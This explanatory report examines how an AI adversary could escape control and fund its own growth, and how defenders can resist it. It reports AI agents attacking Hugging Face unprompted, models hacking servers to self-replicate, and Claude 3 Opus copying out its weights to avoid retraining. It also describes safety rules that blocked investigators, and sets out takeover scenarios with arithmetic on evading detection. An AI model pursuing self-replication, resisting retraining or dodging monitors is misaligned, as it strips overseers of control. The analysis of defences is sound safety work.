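North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under false names to earn money for its government. The companies send laptops to addresses in the United States, so the workers need someone there to keep the machines running and connected. Christina Chapman of Arizona did this for about three years after a stranger approached her on LinkedIn. The US Justice Department says the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators found more than 90 laptops at Chapman's home, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years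 in prison.

One helper therefore gave many workers a presence in the country. An AI adversary that wanted jobs, company laptops or access to internal networks could use a host in the same way. It might have more trouble with video interviews than the North Koreans did, although software that generates a moving face in real time has made those interviews a weaker check.

A *money mule* receives stolen money in their own bank account and passes it on, usually for a share. Some mules know the money is stolen, while others think they have a job processing payments. Europol, the European Union's police agency, co-ordinates an annual campaign against them and publishes the results.

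| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Arrests per 100 mules identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 10 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 28 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 9 |

The last column overstates a mule's risk of arrest, because some of those arrested may have been recruiters and many mules go unidentified. An arrest may matter less to the adversary than a frozen account. The figures also show how easily criminals find mules, with police identifying 57 for every recruiter in 2021.

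Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of recruiting people for sabotage through messaging apps, especially Telegram. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, 20-year-old Dylan Earl, had taken instructions on Telegram from an account linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. He recruited others to start the fire, and one of them filmed it. Whoever ran the account later complained that Earl had acted too early and without approval, and told him he could not be paid as a result. A court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

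In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager planted a device that started a fire in an IKEA shop in Vilnius, for a promised €10,000 and a used BMW. A Lithuanian court sentenced him to three years and four months in prison. That July, four parcels containing incendiary devices left Vilnius by courier. Three caught fire, in Germany, Poland and Britain, and the fourth failed. Lithuanian prosecutors named 15 suspects from several countries in the parcel case.

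These cases show that a few thousand euros can be enough to persuade a person to commit a serious crime for someone they have never met, and that the police tend to catch the helpers and not the people who sent the instructions. The cases cannot provide a reliable failure rate, because investigators hear about fires more often than about recruits who took the money and did nothing.

### Why helpers are a liability

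People work at human speed, so a plan that depends on them gives defenders more time than a purely digital attack would. Helpers also do poor work, particularly if they do not know what matters. A courier who thinks a parcel contains samples may leave it with a neighbour. The adversary could explain why the delivery is important, but the courier would then have more to tell the police. Asking for photographs as proof prevents some of these problems, although a dishonest helper can fake them.

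Hiring spare helpers makes the work more reliable but increases the risk of exposure. Suppose a plan has five jobs and each helper succeeds 80% of the time. With one helper per job, all five jobs get done 33% of the time. With two helpers per job, only one of whom needs to succeed, this rises to 82%. But if each helper independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure rises from 23% with five helpers to 40% with ten, and would be 92% with 50.

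The plan could continue even after a worker exposes it, because someone who made one phone call can give investigators little more than a script and an account name. An AI adversary could spread the work over many such people and replace those who left, as long as the workers' reports did not reach anyone who could connect them. Police would also have no leader to arrest, although they could still seize the hardware the AI runs on.

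Payments can lead investigators to that hardware. RentAHuman pays workers through the payment company Stripe, according to Clubic, so a business with its own legal obligations has records of who was paid. Bank transfers and most cryptocurrency payments also leave records. If the adversary uses the same accounts to pay helpers and rent servers, one arrest could expose both the helpers and the servers.

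The people who could help an AI adversary most are also the most dangerous to it. An ally who rented the building that housed its servers would know where they are, and would have a strong reason to tell the police, because many courts reduce the sentences of defendants who co-operate.

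## How the advantages feed one another

In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI adversary earns its own money. Its copies look for exploits, which give them access to information they can turn into money. The adversary spends that money on human help and on renting servers to run more copies, which find more exploits. Human criminals have already managed most of these steps individually, but if each round funds a larger one, an adversary that starts with a few copies could become powerful.

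### The loop, link by link

Many agents have completed parts of this loop without anyone guiding their individual steps. Fewer have completed a part that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

The newest evidence is for the last link, from compute to more copies. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models had broken into laboratory servers and installed working copies of a model on them. The researchers told the models to do this but gave no help after the first prompt.

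| Link | Evidence | Did an AI system do it without human direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies find exploits | OpenAI's agents found a way into Hugging Face | Yes; nobody had asked them to attack the company |
| Exploits yield information | The same agents downloaded private code | Yes, but they wanted clues about a test, not something to sell |
| Information yields money | Criminals traded on stolen news; GPT-4 traded on a tip in a simulation | No; people did all the real trading |
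| Money buys compute | Models rented cloud servers in tests but had trouble with identity checks | Partly; people set the tasks |
| Money buys human help | GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker; an agent chose staff for a shop | Partly; people supplied the money and the legal identity |
| Compute runs more copies | Models installed copies on hacked laboratory servers | Yes, after one prompt that told them to do it |

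The evidence is weakest for turning information into money, but an agent could also earn money legally. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of what an AI system would need to support itself, cites a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a 2025 test in which leading agents succeeded at only about 2.5% of freelance projects, such as animation and architectural design. Newer agents may do better.

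The blog's $200 comes to about $29 a day, before costs. According to Air and colleagues, renting a chip that can run a small but capable model costs $1 to $2 an hour, which is $24 to $48 a day. The blog's income would have covered the rent only at the cheaper end of that range.

An agent with money also needs someone who will sell it compute. Some cloud suppliers and some services that run models for customers accept cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues. But a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), warns that being able to pay automatically does not make an agent independent, since whoever operates the model or its servers can still switch them off. An agent that relies on a single hosting account stops running if the host closes that account, however much money the agent has.

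### Stealing compute instead of buying it

The agents in the Palisade experiment needed no money because they took over hardware instead of paying for it. Each agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get a password for the server, and copy over a model and the software to run it.

The researchers gave one prompt to an agent on a rented machine in Canada. The agent ran Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with openly available weights. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed a copy of itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The machines had different flaws, and the prompt contained no exploit and no information about later targets. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

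At that rate of one new copy every 54 minutes, a single copy would become more than 100 million in a day if every copy kept reproducing. The supply of suitable servers would therefore limit growth long before copying speed did. A suitable server needs an exploitable flaw, enough memory and the right kind of chip. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this because their prompt named the target. Their test servers also had no defences, and each had one easy flaw and a password stored where real web applications rarely keep one.

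The demonstration on rented machines shows that such a chain is possible, but one success is weak evidence of how often it works. In repeated tests against the first target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, managed 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one try at each, it would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. A real adversary could retry, as long as its failures did not alert anyone.

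The best commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. But these models copied Qwen because they couldn't access their own weights, which were on their developer's servers. Each new copy would therefore have had only Qwen's ability. To copy its own abilities this way, a leading model would also have to steal its own weights.

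The agents were following orders, so the experiment measured their ability. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% of control trials.

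### When a copy pays for its successor

A simple model shows when the loop would grow. Suppose each copy earns *w* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, and a new copy costs *k* dollars to set up. If defenders find and remove a fraction *h* of the copies each day, and the adversary spends all its profit on new ones, the number of copies grows each day by

(*w* − *c*) / *k* − *h*.

For example, let *w* be $12, *c* $10 and *k* $100. A hundred copies then make a profit of $200 a day, enough for two more, so their number grows by 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. Each copy takes 50 days to earn the $100 for another. If defenders remove 2% of the copies a day, growth stops, because a copy then survives for 50 days on average, just long enough to fund its replacement.

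| Copies removed each day | Growth each day | What 100 copies become in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | About 138,000 |
| 1% | 1% | About 3,800 |
| 2% | None | 100 |
| 3% | −1% | About 3 |

These prices are invented, and because the profit margin is so thin, small changes in them greatly affect growth. If earnings fall by a dollar, growth halves. If running costs fall to $5, growth rises to 7% a day and the copies double in about ten days. But cheaper AI would not necessarily help an adversary grow faster, because customers who can run the same models cheaply themselves will pay less for the work, so *w* would probably fall too.

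Qu and colleagues give two conditions for an agent to keep going. Its revenue has to cover its costs, including those of failed attempts, and it has to make new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. The formula links these conditions through the cost of setting up a copy. An agent that only breaks even can survive if nobody is looking for it, but it cannot replace the copies that defenders remove.

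Running a copy on a hacked server incurs no rent, so *c* is close to zero. With the same earnings and setup cost, such copies would grow by 12% a day before removals. Defenders might find them sooner, since owners monitor such expensive hardware. If defenders removed half of them within 11 days, the median time Mandiant reported for detecting intruders in 2024, they would remove about 6% a day. The copies would still double in about 12 days, but they would die out if defenders removed half within five days.

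The formula gives averages, which can mislead when there are only a few copies. Suppose each copy reproduces at random at a rate of 2% a day, and defenders remove each one independently at 1% a day. A single copy and all its descendants would then die out half the time. With ten copies at the start, the chance of them all dying out would be about one in a thousand. Catching an adversary while it is very small therefore helps defenders much more than the average growth rate suggests.

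The ten copies are safer only if defenders have to find them one by one. If they share a cloud account, closing it removes them all. Qu and colleagues describe the same weakness in copies that share a wallet, which the developer can stop by withdrawing the money. Separate wallets avoid this, but a developer who runs such a system for profit has less reason to choose them. As a compromise, each copy could keep its own wallet and send part of its surplus to the developer. If each sent half, growth in the example would fall from 2% to 1% a day.

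### When copies compete with one another

The example so far assumes that the ten-thousandth copy earns as much as the first, but copies would compete for the same freelance jobs and look for the same easy victims. In the earlier trading example, a hundred times as much money produced only about 60 times the profit, because the trader's own orders moved the price.

Suppose every 5,000 copies reduce what each copy earns by $1 a day, so that with *n* copies

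*w* = 12 − *n* / 5,000.

| Number of copies | Earnings per copy each day | Growth each day, with no removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $11.98 | 1.98% |
| 2,500 | $11.50 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | $11.00 | 1% |
| 7,500 | $10.50 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | $10.00 | None |

Starting from 100, the adversary would now have a little over 9,000 copies after a year instead of 138,000. Growth would stop at 10,000 copies if defenders did nothing, and at 5,000 if they removed 1% a day.

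At 10,000 copies, each copy would earn exactly what it cost, so the adversary would also have no money left to pay people. Its total profit would be highest at 5,000 copies, at $5,000 a day, so an adversary that wanted to hire helpers would do better to stop copying there.

The AI could raise the limit on its growth by finding a new source of income or a cheaper way to run. A group of copies might grow quickly, stall for months, then grow again after one of them found a new kind of victim. A period without growth would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

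### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

The growth model doesn't show where attempts fail within each round of the loop, but the Palisade tests do. In the 47 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse, it gained full control of the server 30 times. It was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but the second agent started in only 15 of those 30 runs. Nine of the 47 runs (19%) ended with a working copy. If the second agent had always started and the later steps had succeeded as often as before, the rate would have been 38%. Perfecting a step that already worked 97% of the time would have made almost no difference.

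Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds 70% of the time. All five succeed in only 17% of attempts, but with 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. This is one of the strongest reasons to worry about copying, because many copies of a model that usually fails can still succeed almost every time as a group.

That result assumes the attempts are independent. If every copy fails at the same step because of a shared blind spot, 20 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. Each attempt may also attract attention. If each has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is only 12%.

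But the adversary does not have to make all 20 attempts. Suppose it makes one at a time, stops at the first success and has to give up if anybody notices. It then has about a 60% chance of success, compared with 17% for a single attempt. It could do better by attacking unrelated victims who would not warn each other.

### What the published scenarios rely on

In 2023 Steinhardt wrote four short scenarios about a hypothetical model of 2030 that hacks better than people, thinks five times as fast and plans about as well. He did not think any of them likely in detail, but he put the probability that something like each one would be possible at 3 to 20%. In the first, a user asks the model to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The model breaks into other computers to get more compute and information, then attacks power grids and communications so that people cannot shut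 it down. The others involve ruthless competition between companies, a government cyberattack that spreads out of control, and terrorists who use a stolen biology model.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell a longer story about a fictional company whose models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of its AI research. In one of the story's two endings, the models take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, tell another story, about an AI system called Sable, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

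| Scenario | Links it relies on | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's fact-collecting model | Exploits provide compute, which runs thousands of copies | Training has given the model a drive to acquire information |
| Steinhardt's competing companies | AI systems earn money, and their owners spread them | Companies hand over decisions and weaken safety limits |
| Steinhardt's runaway cyberattack | Exploits provide compute, which runs more copies | Versions small enough for ordinary machines can still hack well |
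| Steinhardt's terrorists | Human help, from recruited biologists | A much better biology model, and two years of laboratory work |
| Agent-4 and Agent-5 | At first none, because the company supplies the compute | The company keeps using its models despite warnings |
| Sable | Every link | New abilities in memory and reasoning, and success in hiding its plans |

Sable comes closest to completing the loop. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file. It then gains access to 2,000 chips through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting computing capacity from existing server farms. Later, its copies work as remote freelancers, using generated video to get through interviews, and act through human proxies.

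The book deliberately leaves the mix of advantages open. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario that showed how many options an escaped AI would have. They also think it plausible that the company could simply have told Sable to improve itself until it became superintelligent, in which case Sable would hardly have needed the loop.

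Sable also starts with abilities that current models lack. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's description of Sable running on 200,000 chips as "200,000 brains sharing memories". The video instead uses many separate copies that reason in ordinary text, because its makers think better versions of existing technology might be enough. This makes the story more relevant to current models, but the copies find it harder to coordinate because they have to exchange messages that defenders may be able to read.

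In *AI 2027*, the AI model Agent-4 has little use for the loop in which these advantages feed one another. The company's safety team finds that an earlier model, Agent-2, could probably break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Agent-4 is more capable and its goals conflict with the company's, but it stays where it is because the company will give it more responsibility and let it design its own successor as long as it seems obedient. In that part of the story, only Chinese spies steal model weights.

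Karnofsky, too, expected people to do most of the copying. In his default scenario in Cold Takes, companies create huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and these systems mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together. In the growth model, customers willingly pay both *c* and *k*, and nobody removes any copies because nobody sees a reason to. Limits on hacking or on earning money would barely slow such growth. The argument then depends much more on whether people can recognise that a system is deceiving them.

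According to Air and colleagues, METR in 2024 defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat, called rogue replication. Sable would fit that description, but Agent-4 would not while it still worked for the company.

Steinhardt calculated that running 2,500 copies of an AI at human speed would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A cloud company with 3,500 leading chips could supply that using about 30% of them. Engineers told him that a large model would run about a thousand times less efficiently on home computers, so he concluded that an adversary would do better to attack smaller data centres, assuming the largest were too well guarded.

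Steinhardt also consulted a computer security researcher, who was very unsure how many machines such an attack could reach. The researcher mentioned Slammer, a program that spread to many machines very quickly, but thought security had improved since then. Looking into the details made Steinhardt somewhat less worried about hacking and biological weapons. He considered the scenarios about competing companies and the runaway cyberattack the most plausible.

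### The slowest link

The slowest steps in an attack limit how much an adversary gains from faster models. Suppose an adversary spends an hour breaking into a company, an hour reading its email, 14 days waiting for the next earnings announcement, five days withdrawing the profit and one day renting more servers. Each round takes 20 days and two hours, and faster models could save at most the two hours, as Amdahl's law would predict.

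Even so, a slow loop can grow quickly if each round is profitable enough. The slowest link would limit an adversary to about 18 rounds of this length a year. If its money grew by 10% each round, it would end the year with more than five times as much. If its money doubled each round, it would end with more than 200,000 times as much, unless it first ran out of stolen news or moved the market too far.

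Even *AI 2027*, which forecasts very rapid progress, predicts that much of the AI's speed will be lost outside the software. In its scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. The company's research becomes only about four times faster, partly because experiments still need compute. Later, an economy of robots and factories takes about a year to double.

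An AI adversary could choose among several routes. If trading were too slow, it could steal cryptocurrency, and if a cloud company asked for a passport, it could hack a server or find a person to rent one. Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes that AI systems could "mix-and-match" their methods.

Alternative routes help the adversary a great deal when every link has them. Suppose the loop has five links, and each route through a link works half the time. With one route per link, the adversary completes the loop 3% of the time. With three independent routes per link, at least one works 87.5% of the time, and the adversary completes the loop 51% of the time. If one link has only a single route, that figure falls to 29%.

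An adversary has many ways to get money, and some take minutes. But nearly all the ways to run a leading model require data-centre chips, whether the adversary rents them, steals time on them or persuades an ally to buy them. The newsletter Import AI (2025) made a similar point about self-spreading malware driven by AI. Language models are so large and need so much computing power that the malware would have to run them on the machines it infects.

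Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general answer, which SuperSummary reports as a comparison with a chess program: a human player cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The comparison works for a system far more capable than its opponents, but not for one with the skills of an able professional, because the result between two roughly equal players depends on the moves. Anyone who thinks such a professional-level system could win has to show how it would get through the hardest links.

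The need for data-centre chips may also become less of an obstacle as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across the four rented machines, is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, according to Air and colleagues. It can hack only easy targets so far, but a model of that size that could break into well-defended computers would have far more places to run.

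## What defenders can set against these advantages

Even if each copy of a model usually fails, the group can still succeed, because only one copy has to get through. Defenders can make success much harder by forcing every attempt to pass several barriers in a row.

### Layers of defence

An intruder who gets past a company's firewall may still need a password and an account with wider permissions, and has to avoid software that looks for unusual behaviour. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calculated how many such layers could hold off a huge number of AI attackers inventive enough to try different approaches (*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, 2025).

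Suppose an attacker has to beat *n* layers and each fails with probability *p*. If the layers fail independently, one attempt succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Lohn's example uses weak layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them let through about one attempt in 4,600, so five attempts carry a risk of about 0.1%. To keep the risk the same against five million attempts, defenders need about 27 layers. They can offset a millionfold increase in attempts with less than three times as many layers because each new layer multiplies the number of attempts the adversary needs by 2.3.

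Fewer layers are needed if each one is better. If each layer failed only 10% of the time, ten would be enough against the five million attempts. This matters because, as Lohn notes, defences cost money and get in the way of people's work. Staff who had to pass 27 checks to open a file would soon find ways around some of them.

Some defences only delay an intruder, which helps if somebody is looking for one. Let *λ* be the rate at which defenders detect intruders and *τ* the time needed to pass a layer. The chance that one attempt passes all *n* layers unseen is

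e<sup>−*λτn*</sup>.

When *λτ* is 1, the chance of passing ten layers unseen is about 0.005%. If attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, this chance stays the same, because *λ* rises by the same factor as *τ* falls. Attackers can then make more attempts each week, but two or three extra layers would make up for that. If only the attackers become ten times faster, *λτ* falls to 0.1 and the chance rises to 37%. The defenders would then need 100 layers to get back to 0.005%.

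On this model, a speed advantage over its defenders helps an adversary much more than having more copies does. Defenders can narrow the gap by slowing the adversary down as well as by speeding up. Lohn suggests requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave the network and locking accounts after failed logins. He also points out that attackers often choose to work slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

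Real attackers also learn from their failures. In another version of the model, once an attacker beats a layer, it stays beaten for that attacker. The layers then protect the organisation only by forcing the attacker to make many attempts, each of which defenders might notice. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, an attacker fails about 285 times on the way in. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each failure, the attacker gets through unseen about once in two million campaigns. Lohn finds that even 100,000 such attackers together have less than a 5% chance of even one breach. Doubling the number of attackers would raise that chance to about 9%, while doubling the layers would cut it to roughly one in 50 million.

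Lohn assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, and that defenders repair every beaten layer when they catch someone. Both assumptions could fail against an AI adversary. Copies that shared their discoveries, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, could attack one layer many times at once, then all move on when one succeeded. Their 285 failures would set off about 14 alarms, but if each layer took four minutes, the copies would get through all 15 layers in an hour. A team that takes 16 hours to respond by hand would not have repaired anything by then. Automatic blocking would restore some of the protection. Repairs made in response to one attacker also stop any others using the same hole, a benefit to defenders that Lohn leaves out.

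### When layers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if one layer's failure doesn't make the next layer more likely to fail. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding one password that opens every layer. The chance of getting through ten of Lohn's weak layers is then about 1.02%, and adding 17 more lowers it only to 1%.

The Hugging Face attack included a failure of this kind. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's own report by the technology firm noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several server clusters because somebody had mistakenly put its account in the most powerful group. Finding and correcting such a mistake would improve security more than adding another product, particularly if the same administrator account would also control that product.

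The adversary's attempts are not independent either, because copies of one AI share blind spots. If five million attempts contain only as much variety as 5,000 independent ones, the defenders need about 19 weak layers instead of 27. Overlap among the layers still helps the adversary. Lohn offers the model as a starting point for debate, and its numbers are of little use to a particular organisation until somebody has estimated both kinds of overlap.

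### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, password or server that honest users have no reason to touch, so an alarm from one is more likely to be genuine than most alarms. Defenders can therefore act on it with less checking.

Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3, tested whether AI models fall for decoys. They showed 21 models 174 examples of what an intruder might see, such as lists of files and replies from web servers, and asked which lines were worth attacking and which looked like traps. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's summary, reports that the models chose the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the 47 human hackers in an earlier study. Even the most cautious model chose them 61% of the time. When a model identified something as a trap in its reasoning, it still marked it for attack 73% of the time.

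The models also found 78% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people. Decoys distracted the human hackers, who targeted real weaknesses 22% less when decoys were present. The test found no such effect on the models, which tended to go after both decoys and real weaknesses. Decoys may therefore work well for alerting defenders to AI attackers without protecting the real targets.

The test behind these results was closer to a questionnaire than an attack. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered a single prompt, with no tools or memory, and that the test covered only the scouting stage. Marking a trap also had no consequences for the model, whereas using a fake password in a real attack can end it. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (The Straits Times) reports a claim by Snehal Antani,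 chief executive of Horizon3, that decoys and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete". Horizon3 sells security services and has an interest in the result, and Antani conceded that a capable attacker might recognise the deception.

*Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a more realistic test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Agents running seven models started with a low-level account in a test environment on Amazon's cloud. They had two hours to reach protected data, run their own code or gain wider permissions. With ordinary decoys, 70 of 71 runs achieved at least one of these goals. After Tracebit added nine traps that were more elaborate, 13 of 70 runs did.

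One trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. On its own, it cut four models' successful runs from 39 of 40 to two of 40, because some agents believed the report and avoided the real targets. But GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, still succeeded in eight of its ten runs against all nine traps. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in developers' training data.

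Traps that don't stop an attack can still delay it. One trap gave agents encrypted files to crack. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, succeeded in all ten runs with this trap, but took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first goal instead of four. By Lohn's formula, a similar slowdown at every layer would reduce the chance of passing undetected from 37% to about 0.04%. The delay is useful only if defenders can act within half an hour.

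An attacker can also warn its agents about decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) mentions a hacking agent that identified openly available decoy servers 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs of a decoy and 19% of the time when it didn't. But a warning can backfire. In an earlier Tracebit study that hrbrmstr describes, telling AI attackers there might be decoys sharply reduced their success. An agent that distrusts every password it finds may not use the real ones either.

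Decoys can help defenders detect an attacker, but they do not replace ordinary repairs. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small AI model access to a test server that leaked a working key. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 sessions after Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in all 20 when he replaced the leaked key with a fake one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the leak did, but it let the server detect and cut off the attacker in 19 sessions. In an earlier trial, a different model ignored decoys placed near the real key and went straight to the real one. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the study is better evidence about where to put a decoy than about how often a strong attacker would use it.

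Ghifiardi also found that a decoy could catch a legitimate AI agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one, and the server locked it out. Such mistakes will become more common if companies give agents more routine work. The block lasted 15 minutes and affected a single user, so a false alarm does little harm. Defenders can let software take such limited, reversible steps without waiting for a person. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the server was refusing the attacker's requests about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while another user's 100 requests all went through.

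### Finding the flaws first

Software makers can run the same models that attackers use, and they also have the source code. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. By late May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws, according to Techzine. Independent security firms had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real.

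Repairs came much more slowly than discoveries. Anthropic said on 22 May that it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to a notice from Openwall (2026), which runs an open-source security mailing list. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

The gap widened over the following months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The 217 fixed findings are about 0.6% of the total but about 3% of the 7,349 that Anthropic had made public, which is probably a fairer comparison. Some of the rest needed no fix. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and curl's maintainers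 rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) said in June that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to make sense of such figures. The number of fixes may also understate the benefit, because fixing one widely used library protects every program that includes it.

A large company with paid engineers can do much better. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November 2026 release, up from an average of about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday credits AI tools with much of the increase in both discoveries and fixes, though customers still have to install the updates.

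How much these fixes help depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker finds ten at random. If the maker has fixed 90 of the 100, there is still about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the attacker's ten works. The maker does better if both sides find the same flaws first, as they might when they use similar models. There is some sign of this in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers. Its developers say that other researchers have independently rediscovered flaws that AI tools had found. The developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

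The same overlap makes it dangerous to repair a flaw slowly after finding it. In October 2026 the security companies Calif and Wiz, both using AI, found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on about 70% of websites. Details leaked before PHP's developers, many of them volunteers, had released a fix. Sundararajan's *Black October* cites the chief executive of Cloudflare, a web security company, as saying that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. It also reports that the first fix did not cover older versions. Researchers had suspected such a weakness since 2004 but had not managed to exploit it. Finding it made many websites less safe in the short run, although attackers with similar models might soon have found it too.

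AI may also help defenders remove whole groups of flaws. In *formal verification*, a programmer states mathematically what a program must do and then proves that it always does so. According to Sundararajan, Anthropic announced in October that it had checked more than 100 open-source libraries this way and found errors that trillions of test runs had missed. A proof covers every possible input, so an adversary gains nothing by trying more inputs. But it covers only the requirements someone wrote down, and it does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

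### How Hugging Face used AI to investigate

Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to work out what hundreds of attacking agents had done in its systems. The records contained more than 17,000 actions, and a person who spent a minute on each would have needed about seven working weeks. Most of the actions had failed, so the team also had to separate real damage from dead ends. The team's agents used the full record to rebuild the timeline and list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched. This took hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

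The team first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The analysis required sending these models real attack commands, and their safety rules blocked many of the requests because the rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are openly available, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen passwords inside the company.

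Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one, though a small charity or town council may not have suitable hardware. The company did not conclude that developers should drop their safety rules. A developer could instead check investigators' identities in advance and give them wider access, but that would not help a victim who first applied during an attack.

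AI also helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion, but too late to prevent serious damage. The company credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. According to noze, several of the company's tools had produced alerts during the attack, but nobody had combined them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

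AI gave the defenders close to the attackers' speed in investigation, where they had the complete record and could check the results. They still took too long to decide that an alert was urgent. Repair also involved more than analysis, since the team had to close the original hole, rebuild servers and replace passwords and keys across the company.

### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

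In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine published arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus. Lohn concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer about how AI affects the balance. Some of these arguments apply directly to an AI adversary.

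| Argument in Lohn's review | Whom it favours | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers must get past every defence | Defenders | Agents can try many more ways through |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Defenders | Models can read records that people have no time for |
| Attacks take time | Defenders | Agents have cut some attacks to minutes |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | Copies can make thousands of attempts |
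| Defenders need their systems to keep working | Attackers | AI can write a fix quickly, but a faulty one still does harm |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attackers | Approval may take longer than the attack |

Some writers expect AI to help defenders enough for them to keep up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this case in a reply to *AI 2027*. He accepted much of the story for the sake of argument, but doubted that its superintelligent AI systems could easily finish off humanity with biological weapons, hacking and persuasion. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He wanted society to rely less on hunting down attackers and more on making everyone harder to attack, which he called "armor the sheep". He also wanted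 people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

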